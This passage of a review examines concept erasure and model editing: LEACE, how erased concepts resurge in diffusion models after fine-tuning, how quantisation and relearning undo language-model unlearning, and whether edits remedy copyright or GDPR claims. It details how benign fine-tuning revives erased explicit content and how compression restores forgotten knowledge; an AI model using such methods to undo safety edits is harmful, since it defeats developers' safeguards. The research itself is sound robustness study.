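"Concept erasure" has another meaning in research on language models. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) erases an attribute, such as a person's gender, from the vectors a model uses to represent text. It doesn't change the model's weights or choose a new answer for the model to give.

Their guarantee concerns a representation $X$ and a label $Z$. After LEACE, no linear predictor $b + WX$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. Convex losses include those normally used to train such classifiers. This holds exactly when every class has the same mean:

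$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = j] = \mathbb{E}[X] \ \text{ for every class } j \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{Cov}(X, Z) = 0$$

Equal means are enough because, by Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's expected loss is at least what it would be if every vector were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, the predictor then has only one value to work with. Of all linear transformations with an optional constant shift, LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that achieves this:

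$$r(x) = x - A^{+}\,Q\,A\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

$A$ rescales the centred vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, $Q$ keeps only the part correlated with the label, and $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from representations of short biographies, classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

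LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose one class has the values −2 and 2 and the other −1 and 1, all equally common. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the values separates the classes perfectly. Even a linear cut-off at 1.5 classifies three of the four values correctly. This is possible because the guarantee applies only to convex losses, and accuracy is not one.

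He, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE's guarantee holds for the data used to calculate the transformation but may not hold for new data or within subgroups. In their example, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung but wants to hide which patients had a chest tube. LEACE left tube status detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that if diagnosis and tube status are associated, no transformation can give the linear guarantee both overall and within each diagnosis without removing all linear signal of the diagnosis.

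LEACE also needs many labelled examples of an attribute, so it is poorly suited to deleting a single phone number. Patil and colleagues excluded this kind of erasure because they wanted to change the weights permanently.

### Facts outside the weights

Deletion should be easier if the model keeps its facts in a database. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested models built this way. After they deleted an entry, the models almost never gave the answer from their weights. But the models still answered 0.7 to 13.6 per cent of questions correctly, depending on the database, mostly because they retrieved similar entries.

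The newest assistants also keep notes about their users separately from the model's weights. Outside researchers cannot edit the weights of a closed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but they can test its memory. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, shows that deleting every message that states a fact may not be enough to remove it, because other messages can refer to it indirectly. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a single question recovered a deleted record from about two thirds of profiles when the memory had several levels, but from none when it was a flat list.

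*MemCut* (2026) measured how often a deleted fact could be recovered from indirect evidence. After the user's own statement of a fact was deleted, assistants answered fewer questions about it, but the fact could still be recovered in 85 to 99 per cent of cases. A further clean-up that searched for related notes left 48 to 86 per cent recoverable. As with Merkel's mother tongue, the remaining facts imply the deleted one, even though each note here is a separate record that can be deleted exactly.

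## Whether the changes survive further training

An edit or erasure is durable if it still holds after the model's weights change again. Someone may later fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) for unrelated reasons, compress its weights so that it runs on a smaller machine, or deliberately retrain it to bring the erased content back. Ordinary fine-tuning is hard to rule out because people download open models largely to adapt them.

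When an erasure fails under further training, old content returns, such as Van Gogh's style. A failed edit instead causes the new content to fade, and the old answer may or may not come back.

### Erased concepts that return

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, called the return of erased concepts "concept resurgence". They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, and checked whether a face recogniser could again identify the erased ones. They ran similar tests with cars, ships, birds and the film character Iron Man. The table shows how often, in per cent, the erased concept appeared before and after fine-tuning.

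| | Celebrities, before | After | Objects, before | After | Iron Man, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ESD** | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| **EraseDiff** | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| **MACE** | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| **UCE** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

EraseDiff is another trained eraser. With three more trained erasers, celebrities also returned after further training, although two of the three had erased them poorly to begin with. Celebrities erased with MACE partly returned but objects did not, and UCE's results hardly changed. On prompts for violence, hate and similar content, UCE's rate of unsafe output also stayed nearly constant, at 64.9 per cent before further training and 67.0 per cent after, but the edit had left much of this content in place from the start.

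Resurgence grew with the amount of fine-tuning, but even a little was enough to cause some. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 1,000 training steps on only 50 pictures produced 16 per cent resurgence, and 20 steps on 250 pictures produced 12 per cent. Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence clearly worse only for ESD. Erased objects also appeared in response to prompts for something else, such as a car in a picture of an airplane, but on less than 1 per cent of prompts.

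The "unrelated" fine-tuning pictures left out the targets but still resembled them. Portraits of ten celebrities have a lot in common with portraits of a hundred others, so the main experiment shows what happens when someone trains on pictures similar to the targets.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on such overlap. Suppose the erased concept corresponds to the direction $(1, 0)$ in the weights and the fine-tuning pushes along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each unit of fine-tuning then also moves the weights 0.6 units back toward the concept. For a simplified linear diffusion model, they derive a lower limit on this effect:

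$$\|P_C\,\nabla L_t\| \ \ge\ 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $\nabla L_t$ is the fine-tuning gradient, $P_C$ keeps only the part of it that lies in the concept's directions, and $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the picture. The overlap $\gamma$ is $0.6^2 = 0.36$ in the example. The paper concludes that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable, but it defines $\gamma$ as the smallest overlap between any fine-tuning direction and the concept. If the fine-tuning also pushes along $(0, 1)$, then $\gamma$ is zero and the formula no longer guarantees any resurgence, although the original push toward the concept is still there. The bound therefore doesn't prove the general claim, though the intuition behind it is reasonable.

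It is also unclear why UCE holds up so well. Suriyakumar and colleagues think it does because it directly redirects the target's name and changes only the cross-attention layers. The choice of layers can't be the whole reason, since ESD also changed those layers in their main tests and the celebrities it had erased returned almost completely.

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found UCE relatively durable, rating it as more robust than ReFACT, which edits the text encoder. When the researchers fine-tuned edited versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, the edits generally weakened. In one case, UCE had changed the gender ratio in pictures of a "CEO" from 0.88 to an even 0.50, and fine-tuning all the weights moved it back to 0.70. However, the researchers used UCE to reduce gender bias and unsafe content, and ReFACT to change how things look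 or who holds an office, so the difference between the methods could come from the tasks.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this problem in *SPQR*. They fine-tune models on harmless data chosen by someone who doesn't know what the developer erased. Many safety methods failed this test, and some models made safe with ESD, RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO produced explicit pictures. A method that resists hostile prompts may therefore still fail after harmless training. For most of the stronger methods, fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, did less harm than fine-tuning all the weights. They saw similar failures in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.

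Their robustness score should be read with care. If $\Delta$ is the rise in harmful output after fine-tuning, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

A model that doesn't change scores 0.5. The formula appears to take $\Delta$ in percentage points, so a small decline can produce a very low score. A model that gets three points worse would score 0.05.

### Erasers designed to resist retraining

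*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) found that deliberate fine-tuning on an erased concept restored it, even when the erasure method had been trained to withstand hostile prompts. The paper's method simulates such fine-tuning during erasure, so that relearning the concept also damages related harmless ones. This makes relearning less useful, but it could also cause problems for people who fine-tune the model for legitimate purposes.

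Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a hardening step after the erasure. They pick concepts that resemble the target, record the directions the network uses to draw them, and train the erased model for another 100 steps, removing those directions from every update. For example, if the similar concepts use the direction $(1, 0)$, an update of $(0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(0, 0.8)$. Hardening takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for meta-unlearning.

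They then fine-tuned the models in ten stages, on material less and less like the target. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30 per cent of the pictures and the pictures matched the prompt nearly as well as the original model's did.

| | Revived without hardening | With hardening |
|---|---|---|
| **ESD-u, Van Gogh** | Stage 6 | Not revived |
| **ESD-u, golf ball** | Stage 1 | Stage 4 |
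| **ESD-x, Van Gogh** | Not revived | Not revived |
| **ESD-x, golf ball** | Stage 4 | Stage 4 |
| **Receler, both** | Not revived | Not revived |

Without hardening, the golf ball came back in the ESD-u model after only 50 fine-tuning pictures. Using pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls as the similar concepts delayed its return until stage 4. Tennis balls and footballs, which belong to the same category as the golf ball but look less like it, delayed its return only until stage 2.

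Van Gogh counted as "not revived", but recognition still peaked at 28.6 per cent, just under the threshold (it had reached 71.4 per cent without hardening). Aladawi and colleagues also claim that the geometry guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but their algorithm applies the projection only during the 100 hardening steps. A later user who trains the model in the ordinary way can move the weights in any direction, as the golf ball result shows. For ESD models, the hardening also continues ESD's own training, so part of the gain may come from more erasure. The method delays revival in some cases, but tests of two concepts in one old generator are too few to establish which cases.

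Other attempts have had mixed results. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method meant to slow relearning, but its theory assumes plain gradient descent. In tests on Stable Diffusion that used Adam, a standard training algorithm, to relearn concepts, the method was about as vulnerable as existing ones. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reverses the effects of leading trained erasers and proposes a replacement, DiMUM, that resists the same attack better. Despite its title, the paper does not claim that DiMUM's erasure is irreversible.

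### Edited facts that fade

Fact edits also weaken under ordinary fine-tuning. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows the efficacy, in per cent, of 1,000 edits from ZsRE before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions.

| | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
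|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-J, MEMIT** | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| **GPT-J, AlphaEdit** | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| **GPT-2 XL, MEMIT** | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| **GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit** | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| **Llama 2 7B, MEMIT** | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| **Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit** | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits fade more than MEMIT's. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned with LoRA, AlphaEdit's score fell by 43 points and MEMIT's by 5, but MEMIT's score was much lower to begin with, and AlphaEdit's was still slightly higher afterward. MEMIT's edits sometimes faded more, as in GPT-2 XL with 10,000 edits, where LoRA lowered MEMIT's score by 42 points and AlphaEdit's by 37. Fine-tuning all the weights did the most damage on average, but it did almost none in GPT-J.

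Their explanation for AlphaEdit's losses is that it stores new facts in directions the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Fine-tuning could then overwrite those directions freely, because doing so doesn't affect the fine-tuning loss. This argument is weak. If the fine-tuning inputs $x$ have no part along an unused direction $u$, then a plain gradient step gives

$$\Delta W\,u = -\eta\,g\,(x^\top u) = 0$$

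where $g$ is the error signal at the layer's output and $\eta$ the step size. Fine-tuning would leave such a direction alone, not overwrite it. (Adam scales each weight's update separately, so this holds only roughly in practice.) More likely, the fine-tuning data does use those directions, or changes in earlier layers alter the subject's key so that it no longer retrieves the edited value. The study does not test either possibility.

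Some failed edits began to work after fine-tuning. For example, one edit was meant to change the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made in the same batch had been suppressing each other, and that fine-tuning removed some of the interfering edits. They give examples but no experiment to support this. Practice at answering questions might also explain the change, since "United States" is not a language.

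They also counted how many individual edits went from success to failure. The figure they highlight is 25.27 per cent, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J followed by LoRA. For the same edits followed by DoRA, a variant of LoRA, they report that efficacy fell by 66 points but that no edits went from success to failure. Either the two measures define success differently or one of the figures is wrong.

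In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tested whether fine-tuning erodes edited facts more than facts from the models' original training. They compared 50 edited facts with 100 original ones, and removed any fine-tuning text that shared keywords with the facts so that the new data could neither contradict nor reinforce them. GPT-2 XL retained about 80 per cent of the original facts after every kind of fine-tuning, but generally a smaller share of the edited ones. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

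Edits could fade during further training even when the model had been highly confident in them. After ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, the model gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992. Before the model had finished one pass of training on 60,000 unrelated web texts, that probability had fallen to 0.126, below that of "Intel". "Microsoft" did not return to the top three predictions.

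When fine-tuning removed a ROME edit in this test, the model usually answered with a related word and seldom with its original answer. Cheng and colleagues found that one model, edited to say that a man worked in Philadelphia, answered "London" after fine-tuning, not the original "Paris", while another returned to its original answer, "India". So a faded edit doesn't simply restore the earlier model, as a failed erasure tends to do. Someone who wanted to correct a fact may now get a new wrong answer, but the edit may still work for someone who only wanted the old answer gone.

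### Why an edit is easier to lose

Wen and Zhang suggest that a model learns an ordinary fact from many differently worded texts and stores it across many layers, whereas an edit uses one wording and changes only one or a few layers. They tested the idea about layers by limiting which of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers the fine-tuning could change. When it changed only layers after the 40th, edited facts survived as well as original ones. When it changed five neighbouring layers, edits were damaged most when those layers were centred on the edited one. This is fairly good evidence that an edit is vulnerable because it is concentrated in one place, although the sample has only 50 edits. The idea about wording remains untested.

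Cheng and colleagues seem to contradict this, but their comparison may have mixed up two models. For Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits, they report efficacy of 98 per cent after fine-tuning all layers, 72 per cent after fine-tuning only the unedited layers, and 66 per cent after fine-tuning only the edited ones. It would be surprising if changing fewer layers removed more edits. However, the 98 per cent figure matches their main results for GPT-2 XL, not Llama 2, as does the corresponding figure for 1,000 edits. Their main results for Llama 2 are 66 per cent with LoRA and 61 per cent with DoRA. If the models were mixed up, the result is no longer surprising, and leaving the edited layers unchanged helps somewhat, as Wen and Zhang found.

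Freezing layers is of limited use because whoever trains the model later has to know which layers to freeze and agree to do it. Wen and Zhang also note that freezing makes training take longer and that many edits could eventually occupy every layer. Fine-tuning is also an unreliable way to remove someone else's malicious edits, since some edits survive it.

### Compression and relearning after deletion

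Compression can undo a deletion without any training. Quantisation, a form of compression, stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities usually change the weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and the compressed format rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.5. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that language models treated with such methods kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83 per cent after compression to four bits.

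Deliberate retraining can teach a model the erased content again, which may partly explain why objects erased with ESD or UCE often returned in *Erased or Dormant?*. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem for language models by retraining on some of the deleted facts and testing on others that can't be inferred from them. This recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The retraining data did not contain the recovered answers, so the weights must still have held them, which is among the clearest evidence that a deletion method suppressed knowledge instead of removing it.

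They also found that facts added in a short extra round of training are easier to unlearn robustly than facts from a model's original training. Researchers often test unlearning on added facts because they know exactly what the model saw, but these tests can make a deletion look more durable than it would be for facts from the original training.

### Models that never learned the material

The most durable option is to keep the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards did. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities, but the models could still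 use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

Distillation approximates retraining from scratch with less computation. A new model is trained to copy the outputs of an unlearned model. Because it never receives the old weights, it picks up the changed behaviour without most of the knowledge left in those weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) also tests a partial version, which damages the unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairs the model by the same copying. At its strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, this version resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. That is still far more computation than an edit, which takes seconds or minutes.

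These tests use different models and measures, so they give only a rough order of durability. An ESD-u erasure of golf balls failed after training on 50 pictures, MACE's erasure of celebrities began to fail within 20 steps, and a ROME edit lost its lead in less than one pass through unrelated text. The filtered models lasted for thousands of steps even though they were retrained on the content that the developers had left out, which is a much harsher test than fine-tuning on other people's portraits. However, filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who learns of a problem only after release must train a new model to use it. Neither filtering nor distillation affects copies of the old model that people have already downloaded.

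## Whether editing a model cures copyright infringement in its training

A developer who discovers after release that a model was trained on unlicensed songs or novels may want to remedy the infringement by editing the model. A remedy undoes a wrong, stops it from continuing or compensates the person who suffered it. Courts order people to destroy unlawful copies, issue injunctions (orders to do something or stop doing it) and award damages. Editing the model doesn't compensate the copyright holder, so it would count as a remedy only if it undid the infringement or stopped it.

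The argument that it can do so has four premises:

1. The wrong lies in what the model holds or produces.
2. The edit ends that.
3. Someone can check that it has.
4. The edit costs less than retraining from scratch.

The easiest premise to defend is that editing a model takes less computing time than retraining it. Making Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter novels took a tiny fraction of the computing time of its original training, but that was only one series of books. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 500 artists from Stable Diffusion, its pictures of everyday scenes got much worse. A large rights holder may own far more than 500 works, and editing would save nothing if removing them all ruined the model.

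### Removal and suppression as legal aims

Whether an edit ends the wrong depends partly on what the law wants ended. Bogen and colleagues, who presented a shorter version of their paper at NeurIPS 2025, separate removal, which targets training data, from suppression, which targets outputs. They count model editing as suppression, because the unwanted data has already shaped the weights. Neither aim secures the other, and they list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do:

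1. **Suppression does not replace removal.** A model that no longer shows a work may still hold it, as the probes of erased image models suggest. If a law requires a developer to take a work out of the training data, suppressing it in the outputs probably isn't enough.
2. **Removal does not guarantee suppression.** A model retrained without any copyrighted images of Spider-Man might still draw something like him, for instance from photographs of people in Halloween costumes.
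3. **A model is not the same as its outputs.** An output also depends on the prompt, so a user can supply the missing material and have the model work with it again.
4. **An output is not the same as its use.** Someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to be liable, while someone who sells it may well be. No change to the model can control which of these happens.
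5. **Unlearning has side effects.** Suppressing Spider-Man may also suppress lawful parodies of him and other superheroes in red and blue.

CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, is an example of the mismatch between removal and suppression. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it does include licensed photographs that people took at places like Disney World. The model draws a recognisable Mickey when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

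Retraining a model without the plaintiff's drawings doesn't reliably show whether they caused a similarity. If the retrained model still produces something similar, a developer might argue that the drawings weren't the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this defence because other copies or imitations of the drawings may remain in the data. A different output doesn't prove that the drawings mattered either, because the order of the examples varies from run to run and two models trained on the same data can therefore give quite different outputs.

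It is difficult to check whether an edit prevents copyright infringement, because an output infringes only if it is "substantially similar" to the protected expression in a work, and no formula measures that. Whether copying a colour scheme is a problem, for example, may depend on the work. The classifiers that researchers use to score erasure can detect Mickey Mouse in a picture, but they cannot determine whether a court would find the picture too close to a particular drawing of him, or excuse it as fair use, the American exception for uses such as criticism and parody. A filter also needs information about what Spider-Man looks like to block him, so the complete system would still contain that information even if the generator had none.

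### Whether an edit comes too late

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference, make a stronger objection. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a method changes the model's outputs perfectly:

$$P_{\text{edited}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{retrained}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

Here $y$ is an output, and the retrained model never saw the contested work. Even then, they argue, the edit doesn't cure the infringement, because infringement lies in the developer's acts, not in the state of the model. The developer infringes by downloading an unlicensed book, and again by training on it. A later filter or edit can't undo those acts, just as returning stolen goods doesn't undo the theft.

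Their argument extends beyond copyright. A developer who ignored a website's ban on scraping may have broken a contract, whatever the model now produces. Training on unlicensed work also saves licence fees and brings a product to market sooner, and editing the model doesn't undo either advantage. They therefore think courts should sometimes take away the developer's profits, or even order the developer to give up the model.

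They add that the weights may themselves be an infringing copy. In American law, a copy has to be fixed in a stable medium, and people must be able to perceive the work in it, if necessary with a machine. A weights file is certainly stable, and researchers have extracted training images from diffusion models. But the objection is weaker against the perfect edit they granted earlier. If the edited model behaves like the retrained one for every prompt, nobody can recover the work by prompting it. They would have to do something else, such as read the model's internal states or train it further. The objection is a good one against existing edits, which often leave material behind.

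The argument from completed acts would also rule out retraining from scratch and destroying the model as remedies, since neither undoes the earlier copying. Yet courts award damages for a car crash even though damages don't undo it. The fact that the copying is complete settles whether the developer is liable, but leaves open what the developer should now do.

This is the best reply to Utsunomiya and colleagues. Some of the harm may be ongoing, because each infringing output is a new infringement and, if weights are copies, so is each new copy of the model. An edit could reduce that harm, and with it the need for an injunction and the eventual damages. Utsunomiya and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe later filters as attempts to limit damages. But they deny that an edit makes the original training lawful, and they are right if that training was unlawful.

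Their own technical proposal is for developers to save checkpoints, or copies of the weights, throughout training, rather than subtract anything from a finished model. If a source turned out to be unauthorised, the developers would go back to the last checkpoint before training reached it and continue without it. This is cleaner than an edit, but developers usually shuffle their training data, which limits how much retraining this avoids. If a source has nine documents scattered at random through the run, the first appears on average a tenth of the way in, so the developer has to repeat about nine-tenths of the training.

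### Whether the weights contain the works

Two European courts disagreed within a week on whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. On 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English High Court judge concluded that the weights of Stable Diffusion hold no copies of the pictures used to train it. On 11 November, the Regional Court of Munich ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the case concerned song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests.

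The Munich court held that the lyrics were present in the models behind ChatGPT in a reproducible form, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied German law's exception for text and data mining to the preparation of training data but not to the training of the model. OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says that the court misunderstood the models, and that they learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve.

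The two cases involved different models and different kinds of work, so both findings of fact could be correct. A model may memorise a famous lyric but retain nothing recognisable of most photographs. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* criticises the Munich court's talk of storage, but accepts that the model could reproduce the lyrics, which it regards as the important point.

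The dispute over whether the weights contain a copy determines what an edit would have to achieve. If they contain no copy, any continuing infringement lies in the outputs, and suppressing the lyrics there could be enough. If the weights do contain a copy, the infringement continues even when no user ever sees the lyrics, and only removing the copy would end it.

The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro*, GEMA's staff and lawyers gathered evidence by entering a song's lyrics, title and style, without describing the melody, and repeating the prompt until the model produced something close to the original. "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176 attempts and "Big in Japan" took 124, while the other four songs took 4 to 14. The court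 compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also discards detail and still counts as a copy. The court did not claim that every model memorises its training data.

So the court inferred what the weights contain from what the model produced. That is reasonable evidence of storage, but the same test would be poor evidence of removal. Suppose the model produces a recognisable "Atemlos" once in 176 attempts on average. To be 95 per cent confident that an edit has lowered the rate, a tester needs $n$ clean outputs in a row, where

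$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{176}\right)^n \le 0.05$$

which gives $n = 526$. That covers one song and one prompt. And as the erasure tests showed, a model can pass every plain prompt and still produce the content by another route. If a court asked only for clean outputs, it could accept a model that still contained the song.

Suno benefited on one claim because its model rarely produced recognisable songs. German law gives authors the right to control whether people can access a work at a time they choose, and the court held that a user who may need 176 attempts has no such access. But the court upheld the claim under a broader right of communication to the public. It also found that even one success in 176 could harm the market, because Suno had 2.21 million visitors in a single month of 2024. If each had entered such a prompt once, the model would have produced about 12,600 recognisable songs.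 Making recognisable outputs rarer may therefore weaken some claims without defeating the whole case.

Neither Munich ruling is final. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union is due to consider memorisation in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google.

### Training as the wrong in American cases

Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that unlicensed training infringes copyright, which American courts have not settled. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, a class action by authors over Anthropic's copying of books for its chatbot Claude, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but he refused to excuse the company's pirated copies. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that Anthropic had kept the pirated copies in a permanent central library, even after deciding not to train on them.

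Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies for 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars per work before fees, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the book files it had downloaded from the pirate libraries. Those files are separate from the model's weights, so editing Claude could not have removed them. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the authors gave up only claims over conduct up to 25 August 2025, and no claims over the model's output. *Bartz* therefore supports Utsunomiya and colleagues on unlawful acquisition but contradicts them on training.

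A later appeal was more favourable to copyright owners. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used 2,243 summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* notes that ROSS never showed the summaries to its users. There was no infringing output to suppress, but the court still held that the use was not fair, partly because it harmed a growing market for licensing such text as training data. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from AI that generates new text or images, so the ruling doesn't decide the question for chatbots.

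A generative model's outputs can affect whether its training was lawful. The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training because it took place in the United States. It read *Bartz* as treating training as transformative (serving a new purpose) because the outputs contained no copies of the books. Suno's outputs resembled the originals, so the court did not accept its training as fair use. It distinguished *Kadrey v Meta*, which Meta won in June 2025, on the same ground. On this reading, suppressing such outputs could help a developer defend the training itself, which is more than Utsunomiya and colleagues allow. But the suppression would have to work before the model produces infringing copies, because an edit made after a complaint can't change what users have already received.

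### What courts have ordered

An order to edit a model would have to specify what the developer must do and how to verify that it was done. *Concord v Anthropic* suggests how hard that is. Music publishers asked a California court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics to train future models. They said they were not asking Anthropic to retrain or withdraw existing models. Judge Eumi Lee denied the request on 25 March 2025.

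Li's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* gives the judge's reasons for denying the injunction. The publishers had not specified how many songs the order would cover, and the number seemed to keep growing, so Anthropic could not have known how to comply. They had also failed to show harm that money couldn't repair. The reputational damage they described came mostly from Claude's outputs, and the two sides had already resolved that part of the request by agreement. Li concludes that the obstacle was a lack of legal clarity, not technical difficulty. But the judge never had to consider whether unlearning works, because nobody had asked her to order it.

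The Munich orders come closer to requiring a change to the weights. OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics and stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It asked for six months to comply, but Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT* reports that the court refused because OpenAI had known about memorisation since 2021 and so had been at least negligent. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the court acknowledged that removing training data from a finished model is difficult but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. Refusing the extra time favours quick measures, such as editing the model, adding a filter or withdrawing the model, over retraining.

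The order against Suno is more explicit. Suno must stop using six songs for training in the United States, stop storing them as parameters in its model, stop offering that model in Germany, and stop distributing adaptations of the songs. Six named songs are a much more definite target for an edit than the publishers' catalogue in *Concord*. An edit that actually removed them might satisfy the ban on storage. It wouldn't necessarily satisfy the ban on offering the model, because Bristows describes that ban as covering the model trained on the works, and an edited version was still trained on them.

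None of these courts ordered an edit or accepted one as a cure, and the *Bartz* settlement did not rely on one. The German orders require a result that an edit might help achieve, but they leave the method to the company.

Bogen and colleagues think unlearning could still count as part of a company's reasonable best efforts. A judge might expect the developer to remove specific works from the training data and suppress related outputs, but might not impose massive fines if the model still occasionally produced something similar. Editing the model would be one reasonable step, alongside filters and terms of use. It would matter most for models that people can download, since the developer can't make those users keep a filter.

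The order against Suno is stricter as written. Each future violation can bring a fine of up to 250,000 euros or up to six months' detention. An edit that reduced recognisable copies of "Atemlos" from one in 176 attempts to one in 10,000 could still leave Suno in breach, because it has millions of visitors.

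## Personal data, false statements about people and illegal images

A songwriter whose lyrics were used in training without a licence may accept payment, but someone who asks a company to delete her home address, or to stop calling her a criminal, usually wants the information removed. In cases like hers, an edit that does what the law requires could be the remedy, and not just a way to limit damages.

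### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data. They need a ground, such as unlawful processing, and there are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. If the data is in a database, the organisation complies by deleting records. Whether the right also applies to a model's weights depends on whether weights can contain personal data, which European regulators have disagreed about.

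Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data. On that view, people can demand erasure of their data from the training files and object to outputs, but they have no claim against the model. Two months later, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators, for an opinion.

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), whether a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, depends on the facts of each case. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data from the model and very unlikely that queries would produce it, intentionally or not. Regulators have to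 consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost and the available technology. They may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can reach.

Existing edits would often fail this test. People who download open models routinely compress them and train them further, and both can bring back deleted knowledge, so a regulator could hardly call these methods unlikely. Searching a model's internal states for traces of a phone number takes more skill, and whether that counts might depend on whose number it is. The test also covers everyone in the training data, so deleting one person's details, however thoroughly, may satisfy that person's request but doesn't make the model anonymous.

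The EDPB also considered what happens to a model after its developer has trained it on personal data unlawfully:

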